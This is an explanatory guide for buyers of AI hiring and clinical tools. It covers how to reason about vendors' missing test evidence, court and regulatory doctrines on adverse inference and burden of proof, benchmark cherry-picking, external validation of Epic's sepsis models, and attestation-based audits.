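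The 20% starting point matters at least as much as the other guesses. The New York auditors were pessimistic enough about hiring tools that starting at 50% would not be absurd for this market. The table shows the risk for three starting points.

| Base rate | After silence, if 45% of sound vendors are silent | After silence, if 10% of sound vendors are silent | After silence (45%) and a refused confidential request |
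|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 57% |
| 20% | 33% | 69% | 75% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% | 92% |

These figures are too imprecise for an employer to report "75%" to its board as a finding. But two conclusions hold at all three base rates in the table. A blank in the brochure is a reason to ask more questions, and a refusal of both confidential offers leaves bias more likely than not. Whether that risk is too high depends on the consequences of a biased ranking, which the employer weighs when deciding whether to buy.

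### Choosing the rates

A buyer can't look up how often vendors with sound products stay silent, but can estimate it from counts of what vendors omit. Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 (54%) gave no performance results. If 20% of vendors have a bad product and 90% of those omit results, they account for 18 of the 54 percentage points. The other 36 points come from the 80% of vendors with sound products, so 45% of those vendors must omit results. The example uses this 45%, but it concerns results by group, which are probably rarer than the general performance results counted in the FactSheets.

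The same counts also limit how high the estimate can go. The risk that a silent vendor is bad can't exceed the base rate of bad vendors divided by the share of all vendors that are silent. With a base rate of 20% and 54% of vendors silent, the limit is 37%, even if every bad vendor is silent. The buyer can calculate this from those two numbers without guessing at anyone's motives.

A buyer should also be careful about multiplying ratios, because gaps with a common cause count roughly as one gap. The employer could treat the vendor's refusal as a second piece of evidence because the 60% and 10% described vendors that were already silent. But it would be wrong to give each of five blanks on a questionnaire a ratio of 2 and multiply them all, which would raise a 20% risk to 89%, when one cautious lawyer may have struck out all five answers.

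### Omissions that everyone makes

An omission that every vendor makes is not evidence of a problem with any one of them, though buyers often treat it as proof. For example, no developer in the Transparency Index adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and test questions. If good and bad vendors are all silent, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate doesn't change. The ceiling calculation gives the same result, because 20% divided by 100% is 20%.

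The error often comes from checking only one vendor. A reviewer may mark down the leading bidder for saying nothing about overlap without noticing that the other bidders say nothing either. Before holding a gap against a vendor, the buyer should look for the same item in every bid and in a few products it isn't considering.

If the buyer's estimate stays at 20%, the buyer hasn't learned that the product is safe. An omission by every vendor doesn't always mean that the whole industry is fine, either. Dranove and Jin describe cigarette makers that were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even though some brands did less harm than others, because disclosure would have hurt sales of every brand. Comparing the makers with each other would not have revealed that harm. When every vendor omits the same important item, the buyer should question its base rate and probably run its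 own test.

### Vendors that admit their limits

The opposite error is to penalise a vendor for being candid. Of the two FactSheet vendors quoted earlier, one reported 79.5% and explained its measure, while the other claimed 90% without explanation. A purchasing team that ranks them by these figures alone will choose the second, although it knows less about that product.

In the market where 40 of the 100 vendors are untested, a vendor that proves it is at level 3 is a better buy than a silent one, which averages 2.4. A buyer who assumes that silent vendors are at level 4 because nothing bad has come up will choose wrongly most of the time and encourage vendors to stay silent. In the laboratory, when receivers had no feedback, senders with a 2 withheld it more than half the time, and this helped them because receivers overrated silence. When feedback made receivers more suspicious, senders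 reported more of their 2s.

Scorecards can unintentionally reward vendors for disclosing nothing. If a form awards ten points for "limitations" and deducts two for each weakness listed, a vendor that leaves the field blank gets full marks. The simplest fix is to score a blank below any specific answer and judge separately whether a disclosed weakness affects the buyer's use.

Suppose the limitations page the employer received says the tool does worst on CVs with long career breaks. The employer can send those CVs straight to a recruiter. A rival tool whose vendor lists no limitations probably has a weak spot too, and the employer would discover it only after rejecting people. Candour doesn't make a product good, though. If the page had said the tool does worst on the jobs the employer is filling, the employer should believe it and look elsewhere.

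The same goes for a vendor that signs a statement saying it has never compared results by group. In the example market, untested vendors average 3 and silent ones 2.4, so an honest "no" from a young company is slightly better news than no reply. The same answer is worse news from a company that has probably chosen not to test. Either way, the employer would have to compare results by group itself before using the tool on real applicants.

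## What courts and regulators infer from missing evidence

The employer's rough odds on a refusal don't settle when it is fair to hold a missing document against somebody. Judges regularly have to decide cases with documents missing, and over three centuries they have worked out when to draw an *adverse inference*, the conclusion that missing evidence would have been unfavourable to the party that failed to produce it. Buyers often draw the same inference without applying the conditions that courts attach to it.

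### When silence counts against someone

The classic English case is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop to learn what it was. The apprentice pretended to weigh it and took out the stones. The boy refused the shop's offer of three halfpence and was given back the empty socket. He sued, but nobody could prove what the missing stones were worth. The judge told the jury that unless the goldsmith produced the jewel and showed that it was not of the best quality, they should "presume the strongest against him" and award the price of the finest, which they did.

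In Armory v Delamirie (1722), the goldsmith could have settled the stone's value by producing it. Although he had acted dishonestly, the jury assumed only the worst that the remaining evidence allowed, which was the price jewellers had given for the finest stone that would fit the socket.

*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) is the strongest American statement of the idea. The manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight on each letter. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing their main films for under 25 cents in the evening or as part of a double bill. The distributors largely went along, and the government accused them of conspiring. In their defence, they called local managers, who denied any agreement, but not the senior executives who had the authority to make one. The Supreme Court counted the executives' absence against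 the distributors, writing that "[s]ilence then becomes evidence of the most convincing character."

The word "then" matters because the government already had the letter and evidence that eight companies had changed their terms in the same way, which was enough to call for an explanation.

The wording of the test varies by country, but courts usually draw an adverse inference only when four conditions are met. The party must have controlled the evidence and had a duty, or at least a fair chance, to produce it. The evidence must bear on a point in dispute, and the party must have no good excuse for its absence, which is the condition parties argue about most.

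In US federal courts, carelessness in losing electronic records is not enough for a judge to presume that they were unfavourable to the party that lost them. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since 2015, covers records such as emails and logs that a party should have kept for a lawsuit but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and that nobody can restore or replace. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair the harm, such as letting both sides tell the jury about the loss. The judge may presume that the records were unfavourable, or tell the jury that it may do so, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of them.

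Before the 2015 rule, some federal courts allowed the inference for mere negligence. The committee that drafted the rule reasoned that a person who destroys a record on purpose probably knows it is damaging, while a careless person loses helpful and damaging records alike. Careless loss therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1, in the previous section's terms.

Legal privilege also excuses silence, for a different reason. A US appeals court had let juries in patent cases assume that a company withholding its lawyers' advice had received bad advice. In *Knorr-Bremse v. Dana* (2004), the court ended that practice because it discouraged companies from speaking frankly to their lawyers. It did not find that companies are equally likely to withhold good and bad advice.

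### Silence cannot fill a hole in the case

An adverse inference strengthens a case that already exists. In *Jones v Dunkel* (1959), which Australian lawyers still cite, a widow sued over a collision between two trucks that killed her husband. The other driver survived but did not testify. The High Court of Australia ordered a new trial because the judge had not properly explained to the jury what it could infer from his absence. If the evidence already supported an inference in the widow's favour, jurors could draw it more confidently because the one person who might have contradicted it had not testified. But they could not use his absence to make up for a lack of evidence.

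*Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) applied similar reasoning to recruitment. Mr Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications, applied for more than 30 technical and managerial jobs at Royal Mail and got none. He claimed race discrimination. Royal Mail's witnesses knew its recruitment process but had not made the decisions, and he argued that the tribunal should have held the decision-makers' absence against the company.

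The UK Supreme Court disagreed. Under British equality law, the claimant must first prove facts from which a tribunal could conclude that discrimination took place, and only then does the employer have to disprove it. The tribunal had little evidence about the people who got the jobs or how their qualifications compared with Mr Efobi's, and the recruiters' absence could not make up for that. Lord Leggatt wrote that drawing inferences from a witness's absence is a matter of common sense. Tribunals should consider whether the witness was available, what the witness could have been expected to add, what other evidence there was on the point, and how important the point was.

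The decision shows how hard it is for an outsider to use an organisation's silence as evidence. Mr Efobi needed information about the successful candidates to get his case started, and Royal Mail had it.

### When a system is too opaque to challenge

European courts have eased this difficulty for claimants facing an opaque system. *Danfoss* (1989) concerned a Danish manufacturer that paid everyone in a grade the same basic wage, then added individual supplements for things like flexibility and training. Employees couldn't tell how the company calculated their supplements. Their union's figures for 157 workers showed that the men earned about 7% more than the women on average. The European Court of Justice ruled that when a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows a difference in average pay across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system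 doesn't discriminate.

This is a shift in the burden of proof, which differs from an adverse inference. The Court was concerned that women could never enforce equal pay if they had to explain a system that only the employer understood. It did not suggest that Danfoss was hiding something. The burden therefore shifts to an honest employer with a badly documented system just as it does to a dishonest one.

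EU legislators have since gone further on pay. Under the Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, an employer that has breached its transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, unless the breach was plainly unintentional and minor.

A job applicant seldom has figures like the Danish union's. Galina Meister, a Russian-born systems engineer, applied to a German firm for a software developer post. The firm rejected her without an interview, advertised a similar post, and rejected her again. She asked who had got the job, and the firm wouldn't say. In *Meister* (2012) the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to that information. But it held that a refusal to give any information can be one of the facts from which a court presumes discrimination, alongside others. The other facts in this case included that the firm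 had not disputed her qualifications and had twice declined to interview her. When the case returned to Germany, the federal labour court still ruled against her.

An employer that ranks applicants with a tool it can't explain has a system roughly like Danfoss's. If rejected applicants in the EU ever obtained selection rates showing a clear gap between men and women, a court might well require the employer to justify the ranking.

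### The EU's new presumption of defect

The most developed rules on missing evidence about software are about to take effect. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law that lets people claim for harm caused by defective products without proving that the maker was at fault. The new directive expressly covers software and AI systems, including those used over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so courts have not yet tested it.

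Under the old EU Product Liability Directive, claimants had to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and many could not. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Key Features of the New EU Product Liability Directive* (2024) reports that failure to prove the defect or the link accounted for 53% of rejected claims. Under the new directive, the burden of proof formally stays with the claimant, but Articles 9 and 10 lighten it.

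Suppose a hospital follows an AI tool's advice on a drug dose, and the patient becomes seriously ill and sues the tool's maker. The lawsuit would proceed roughly as follows.

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the recommended dose and a doctor's opinion that it was far too high.
2. The court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The order can require the vendor to compile a new document from its existing records, and to present technical material in a form that others can understand.
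3. If the vendor argues that the evidence contains trade secrets, the court can restrict who reads it, accept a redacted copy or limit attendance at hearings.
4. If the vendor still fails to disclose, the court must presume that the tool is defective.
5. The vendor may rebut the presumption by proving that the tool was not defective.

A vendor has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so one that never tested its tool can't be in breach for failing to hand over test results. But the court must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, for example by lacking a logging function that the law requires. And where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The patient can establish that difficulty without explaining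 how the AI system works.

A buyer can learn from the order of these steps, but most buyers can't use them. Only people, not companies, have a right to compensation, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. The law covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. So neither the employer nor a rejected applicant could sue the hiring tool's vendor under this law for selling a biased product. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law with similar presumptions for claims based on fault, which would have covered some of these cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

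### Filling the gap first

US trade law distinguishes two responses to missing information that buyers tend to treat as one. When American producers complain that a foreign company is dumping, which usually means selling goods in the US for less than it charges at home, the Department of Commerce asks the exporter for its prices and costs and uses the answers to set the extra duty. Commerce can't force the exporter to answer, so the Tariff Act sets out what Commerce does when information is missing.

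The first step is *neutral gap-filling*. Commerce replaces the missing information with "facts otherwise available", meaning the best other information on file, without assuming that the missing information would have been unfavourable. It does this whether the exporter withheld the information, sent it late, never had it, or supplied figures that Commerce could not verify. Trade law therefore treats an unverifiable claim as missing information, without assuming that it is false.

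Commerce may select facts unfavorable to the exporter from those available only if the exporter "failed to cooperate by not acting to the best of its ability". Before rejecting a deficient answer, Commerce normally has to tell the exporter what is wrong and, where practicable, let the exporter correct it.

A hypothetical exporter must report twelve months of prices to Commerce but has lost the records for two of them in a fire. Commerce could use the other ten months, and if the dumping margin for those months were 8%, the duty would be about 8%. If the exporter had instead ignored the questionnaire, Commerce could use the 30% margin that the American producers alleged in their complaint, after checking that figure against independent sources as far as practicable.

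The 30% rate is partly a penalty, because exporters with bad records would refuse to answer if refusing led to an average duty. Since 2015, the statute has expressly allowed Commerce to set such a rate without showing what it would have been had the exporter cooperated. A buyer may copy the sequence but shouldn't treat a penalty rate as an estimate of how bad the product is.

The standard of cooperation is also stricter than in Rule 37(e). In *Nippon Steel v. United States* (2003), an appeals court held that an exporter must make its maximum effort, and that inattention or poor record-keeping can count as a failure to cooperate even if nobody meant to hide anything. The difference is understandable because an exporter that receives a questionnaire knows exactly what Commerce wants and when, while a company that deleted old emails may not have known that anyone would need them.

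The two steps fit the hiring tool well. The vendor doesn't know what data the language model was trained on, so the employer should fill that gap with the upstream developer's model card and think no worse of the vendor. The employer also shouldn't think worse of the vendor for withholding the names of the four clients whose shortlists it used, because it promised to keep them confidential. The vendor does have the results by group, so if it turns down every reasonable way of sharing them, the employer can move to the second step.

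### The US hiring guidelines and their repeal

One American rule on missing evidence deals directly with hiring. It is in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978 and which are also the source of the 0.8 rule of thumb for selection rates. One of those agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination. The guidelines apply to the "user" of a selection procedure, so in the invented case they would apply to the employer and not to the firm that sold it the tool.

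Under the EEOC's regulations, employers should keep records that show how their selection procedures affect applicants by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has not kept them, federal enforcement agencies may infer that its selection process has an adverse impact, but only if the employer also has an "underutilization" of a group, meaning that the group's share of staff in the job is smaller than its share of the relevant labour market. For example, if women are 40% of the qualified people in an area but 10% of an employer's staff in that job, the agencies may infer from the missing records that the selection process disadvantages women. The missing records would not be enough to support that inference if women were also 40% of the staff.

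The guidelines also let agencies fill gaps in an employer's data. If the employer's figures point to an adverse impact but the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results from a longer period, or from similar employers that used the procedure in the same way. A buyer with few past applicants could likewise ask for results from a comparable customer.

The Trump administration has been dismantling the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they are unconstitutional. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment, and disparate impact means excluding one group disproportionately, even unintentionally. The Office argued that the guidelines push employers to make decisions based on race to avoid liability, and that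 unequal results should lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intentional discrimination. Inferring adverse impact from missing records would be hard to reconcile with that view.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets rules for federal employees, then removed references to the guidelines from its regulations through an interim rule that took effect on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). OPM will decide whether to keep or revise the rule after a 60-day comment period, and federal hiring procedures must still be job-related (OPM, 2026). The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) deleted the department's own copy of the guidelines, which applied to federal contractors, effective 26 October. HR Daily Advisor (2026) describes the deleted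 rules as the only regulations that included the guidelines, but that can be true only of the Labor Department's regulations, because the EEOC has a separate copy.

The EEOC's copy matters most to private employers, and it appears to have survived so far. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explains that the commission planned to repeal it in two parts. A final rule in November, effective in January 2027, would withdraw the interpretive parts, while repealing the record-keeping requirements would first need a proposal and public comments. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the commission has sent a rescission to the White House for review, and no final rule seems to have followed by early December. The sentence about inferring adverse impact is next to the record-keeping duties but reads like interpretation, so it may well be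 withdrawn first. Employers would then, for a time, still have to keep the records, but the guidelines would no longer state that consequence for failing to.

Losing that sentence will change less than it seems, because only federal agencies could draw the inference under it, and applicants can sue without it. The statute has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel also sets out. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

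A vendor's missing documents would hurt an employer at the middle step. An employer that can't show what its ranking tool measures, or that the ranking is related to job performance, may lose there even if the judge infers nothing from the missing documents. The Office of Legal Counsel would make that step much easier for employers by presuming that hiring practices are job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. But as the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out, the Office's opinion does not change the law. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and only Congress or the Supreme Court can remove it.

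### What carries over to a buyer

The four conditions for an adverse inference are a good test of whether a buyer's suspicion is justified. The employer could apply them at three points in its dealings with the vendor. The last row repeats the illustrative risks calculated in the previous section from a base rate of 20%.

| | Brochure omits results by group | Vendor refuses to send the March report | Vendor refuses both a confidential reading and a joint test |
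|---|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor control the evidence? | Unknown, as it may never have tested | Yes, it signed a statement that the comparison took place | Yes |
| Did it have a fair chance to produce it? | No, nobody had asked | Yes | Yes, on terms that protected it |
| Is it relevant to the purchase? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have a good excuse? | Unknown | Possibly, its lawyers' advice | Probably not, unless the sale is too small to justify the work |
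| Risk that the tool is biased | 33% | 43% | 75% |

The legal test and the arithmetic lead to the same conclusion here because each condition rules out an innocent explanation. A court does this through its orders, and a buyer can do it by asking a precise question, allowing time and offering confidentiality. A buyer who skips these steps can still be suspicious, but on much weaker grounds.

A refusal to provide evidence supports a weaker inference when a buyer asks than when a court does, because a company that refuses a buyer risks one sale, while one that defies a court order risks losing the case. Some vendors with good results would refuse a small customer but obey a judge. Commerce's position is closer to the buyer's, since it can't compel a foreign exporter to answer, but it can charge an uncooperative one a higher duty. A buyer's nearest equivalent is to take its money elsewhere,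 so a large government purchaser can expect better answers than a firm of thirty people.

A buyer can also act on weaker evidence than a court can. A civil court generally needs to find a claim more likely than not before it rules for the claimant, because a wrong ruling makes an innocent party pay. An applicant who showed only a 33% risk of bias would lose, but an employer could sensibly decline the tool at that same risk, since a mistaken refusal costs the vendor at most a sale it was not owed.

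That difference also means that vendors can't rely on *Jones v Dunkel* as a defence in a purchase. The vendor is the one asking for something, so it has to make the case, and the buyer doesn't need proof of bias to decide that it has not seen enough to buy the tool. The objection that the buyer has only an unanswered question, and no evidence of bias, would be a strong point in court. Public agencies have less freedom to turn a vendor down this way, because procurement rules generally make them judge bids by criteria they announced in advance. An agency that wants to reject bids for missing test results should say so in the tender.

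Buyers should also distinguish the limits courts set because missing evidence proves little from those they set for other reasons. The intent requirement in Rule 37(e) is of the first kind, because a vendor that lost a test report in an office move has revealed little about what was in it. Buyers should apply the same reasoning. The protection for privileged advice exists so that companies will consult their lawyers, which a buyer has no duty to encourage. A buyer may therefore modestly lower its estimate of a product when the vendor withholds its tests as privileged, even though a US court probably couldn't.

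Finally, the employer can decline a product without claiming that it is biased. Its file can state that the vendor refused two confidential ways of sharing its results and that the employer therefore chose another supplier. That record would be accurate whatever the March comparison found.

### When the missing records belong to the deployer

Once the employer starts using the tool, others will ask the employer for evidence. According to the Daily Report, applicants who think an AI tool unfairly screened them out generally pursue the employer that used it, even though *Mobley v. Workday* shows they can sue vendors too.

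| Rule | How it can catch a deployer |
|---|---|
| US Rule 37(e) | It lets rankings or logs disappear after it should have expected a lawsuit |
| *Danfoss* and *Meister* | It can't explain an opaque system that disadvantages a group, or tells a rejected applicant nothing |
| EU product liability | It modifies the product so much that it counts as the manufacturer |
| US hiring guidelines, while they last | It kept no records of selection rates and employs few people from a group |

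Lost logs are the most likely problem, because a vendor's system may hold them and delete them on a schedule. US courts often treat documents as within a party's control if it has a legal right to obtain them, so an employer can be responsible for records on the vendor's servers. Suppose the tool deletes its rankings after 90 days and a rejected applicant's lawyer writes on day 60. The employer has 30 days to stop the deletion. If it merely forgets, the intent requirement should protect it from the worst inference, but it will still lose any evidence in those rankings that would have helped its defence. National Law Review similarly warns, in discussing the guidelines, that an employer that discards its records because an agency no longer requires them may be destroying its best evidence.

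Under the European Union's new product liability directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A hospital that retrained a purchased dosing tool on its own patients' data might qualify, depending on how much the retraining changed the tool's performance and risks. An injured patient could then ask the court to order the hospital to disclose its evidence, and the court would presume the tool was defective if the hospital failed to do so. The hospital would have a defence if it could prove that the defect was in a part of the tool it hadn't changed. To prove that, it would need documentation of how the original tool worked and performed in tests, which the vendor may have declined to provide.

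The record the employer has kept since it first saw the brochure could also become evidence, and it could help either side. The dated questions and the two confidential offers would show that the employer made a serious effort to find out whether the tool was biased. The entry "results by group: refused" would show that the employer knew what was missing. If it then used the tool on real applicants without testing it, the applicants' lawyers would want to read that entry to the jury. Keeping no record would be worse, since the employer would have nothing to show that it had asked.

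## Checking a vendor's claims and testing the system yourself

An employer whose vendor refused to provide results by group can still get them by testing the tool itself. Testing takes staff time, so the employer should first work out how well supported the vendor's existing claims are. It can't tell from "90% accuracy" in a brochure whether the figure comes from a salesperson's impression or from 2,000 marked cases.

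### Grading a claim

This table grades claims by how much of them a buyer could check, with the weakest first.

| What stands behind the claim | What it might look like for the ranking tool | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only the vendor's word | "Highly accurate" | Everything |
| A number without its test data | "90% accuracy based on internal testing" | The measure, the choice of cases, and any tests the vendor left out |
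| A test that others can repeat | The score, plus anonymised CVs, the tool's settings and the marking rules | The vendor chose the test, and its CVs may be unlike the buyer's |
| A test by a named outsider | A report signed by a university or testing firm | Who paid, and what the vendor let them see |
| A test on the buyer's own cases | The tool's ranking of the employer's past applicants | Too few cases, or mistakes in the buyer's marking |

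The employer's vendor has since explained that its 90% figure is the rate of agreement with recruiters on 2,000 applicants. The claim is now clearer, but it stays in the second row because the employer still can't repeat the test.

Most published test results also lack details needed to run the test again. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) checked a database of about 100,000 results covering 5,816 models for basic settings, such as the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how much the answers vary. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported on the same model and test, the developers' entries gave none of these settings and the outsiders' gave about 17% of them. Some of the missing settings may be in papers that the database doesn't draw on, but a buyer would have to find them.

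Buyers can also rarely compare scores from different sources, because in 98.2% of cases only one party had reported how a given model did on a given test. Of the 181 sets of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, 94 differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. The researchers didn't allow for chance variation, so some of those differences may mean little. Still, a buyer who finds one good score for a product should look for another organisation's result before relying on it.

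Scores reported under the same test name can also come from different questions. Reuel and colleagues trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" to one part of a 500-question version of that test, so a buyer may not be able to compare it directly with another model's "MATH" score.

An outside evaluator can still test the wrong thing. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* points out that independence reduces one conflict of interest but doesn't fix a weak test. It advises buyers to record who designed, ran and reviewed the test, and what each of them knew about the subject. A named evaluator is more useful than "an independent lab" because the buyer can call them and ask about the test.

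### What certificates cover

Vendors sometimes answer a question about accuracy with a certificate. The most common one in the US is SOC 2, a report in which an independent accounting firm assesses a company's controls. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) explains that the report always covers security, but that availability, confidentiality, privacy and "processing integrity" are optional. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period of time, so it is stronger evidence than a report on their design alone.

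Baker Tilly, an accounting firm, defines processing integrity as processing that is "complete, valid, accurate, timely, and authorized to meet the entity's objectives". Those objectives are the vendor's, not the employer's, so an auditor could confirm that the tool scored every CV once and sent each score to the right customer without checking whether the scores were any good.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Bodies such as BSI, the British standards organisation, certify companies against it. The certificate covers how the company works. CyberSaint's *What is ISO 42001 Certification?* states that the standard does not govern "the safety of any individual model", and AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* contrasts the standard's focus on organisational practices with the EU AI Act's focus on individual systems. The older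 ISO/IEC 27001 is a similar standard for information security.

These certificates are worth having, since an employer handing over thousands of CVs should care whether the vendor can keep them safe. A 42001 certificate also gives the buyer a reason to ask for test records. A company with a certified process for managing AI ought to have them, and it would be odd for the company to reply that nobody has tested the product.

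### Publishing the best of many results

A vendor can mislead a buyer with a true number by running many tests and publishing only the best result. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, a public website where users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, and developers advertise high scores.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let a few developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had 27 private versions on the site before it released Llama 4. The version on the leaderboard also wasn't guaranteed to be the one customers could use. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these developers, and the study began with Cohere's complaints about its own treatment. But the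 researchers also ran an experiment whose results don't depend on anyone's motives.

The researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies or laboratories in between. The margins of error overlapped, so the gap was probably luck, but a developer allowed to choose between the scores would still have gained 17 points. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. How much a developer gains from testing many versions is less certain. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

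The same thing can happen with a hiring tool. Suppose a vendor has 20 versions, each right 84% of the time, and tests each on 200 applicants. The best of the 20 will score about 89% on average, by luck. If the vendor sells that version and advertises the 89% score, it hasn't lied, but customers will get 84% accuracy.

Besides selecting the best score, a vendor can train a model towards the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A buyer whose work looks nothing like the Arena would have gained little from the higher-scoring model.

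A complete list of the vendor's tests would show whether it reported only the result of a lucky version. Testing on new cases addresses this problem because that version would have to be lucky again. It also prevents the vendor from having trained on the test questions, which matters because developers don't adequately disclose overlap between training data and test questions.

### When outsiders tested a vendor's tool

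Epic Systems, the largest American supplier of hospital record software, sells models that predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the first version, released in 2018, when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients.

The usual measure for such a model is the AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who doesn't. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the Michigan team's 2021 paper, reports 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. In that study, the model raised an alert for 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was right.

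According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Its model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of health authorities and ignored scores from after a doctor had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as sepsis and when it starts.

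The ranking tool's 90% figure has the same weakness. It measures agreement with recruiters, so a tool that repeated all their mistakes could score 100%.

Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time the outside results were much closer to its own. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against Epic's 0.83 to 0.86. The new version beat the old one at every site. (The researchers' source for Epic's figures was a Microsoft Teams meeting with two of its staff, which gives some idea of how a buyer would have had to find them.)

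Even so, a hospital couldn't have copied another's settings and expected the same results. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and the headline figures exclude 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria before a count was available. All four systems had first tuned the model on their own records, so the study can't show how well the model works without tuning.

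Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's models, published before the four-site study:

| Epic model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Death, to prompt end-of-life planning | 0.89 | 0.76 |
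| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Patel and colleagues classify the sepsis, end-of-life and readmission models as falling below Epic's range. The readmission gap is small, and the end-of-life gap may be largely due to which patients were studied. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only cancer patients, while the one covering older adults in general found 0.82. Results also varied between hospitals for every model. In one study of nine hospitals, the first sepsis model scored from 0.54 to 0.72.

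A buyer could reasonably expect a vendor's figure to be somewhat too high for the buyer's own site, but these studies don't support adjusting every figure by a standard amount. A hospital could not have told from the documents which of two Epic figures was about right and which was badly off.

### Signed proof of a test

Some researchers want test results to be checkable even when the vendor keeps its model secret and the tester keeps its questions secret. Their main method relies on a *secure enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the company running the machine can't read it. The chip maker builds in a secret key, which the chip uses to sign a digital fingerprint of the software inside the enclave. Outsiders can then check that signature. This process is called *attestation*.

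Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out how a test would work:

1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and questions.
2. The vendor sends its encrypted model to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces a score, with a signed statement tying that score to the fingerprints of the model and the test.
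4. The statement goes into a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model in an enclave, the customer can check that it is the model that got the score.

The last step would be especially useful to a buyer, because it rules out a vendor testing one version and selling another. But the prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small model, compressed to fit, on ordinary processors for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in enclaves to cut most of that cost.

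*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by a mostly Google team, reports a pilot on such a GPU. The team tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, on safety questions from the industry benchmark AILuminate that no model had seen before. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions. Google couldn't read the questions, and the testers couldn't inspect the model. The team reported a computing overhead of under 5% and found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing.

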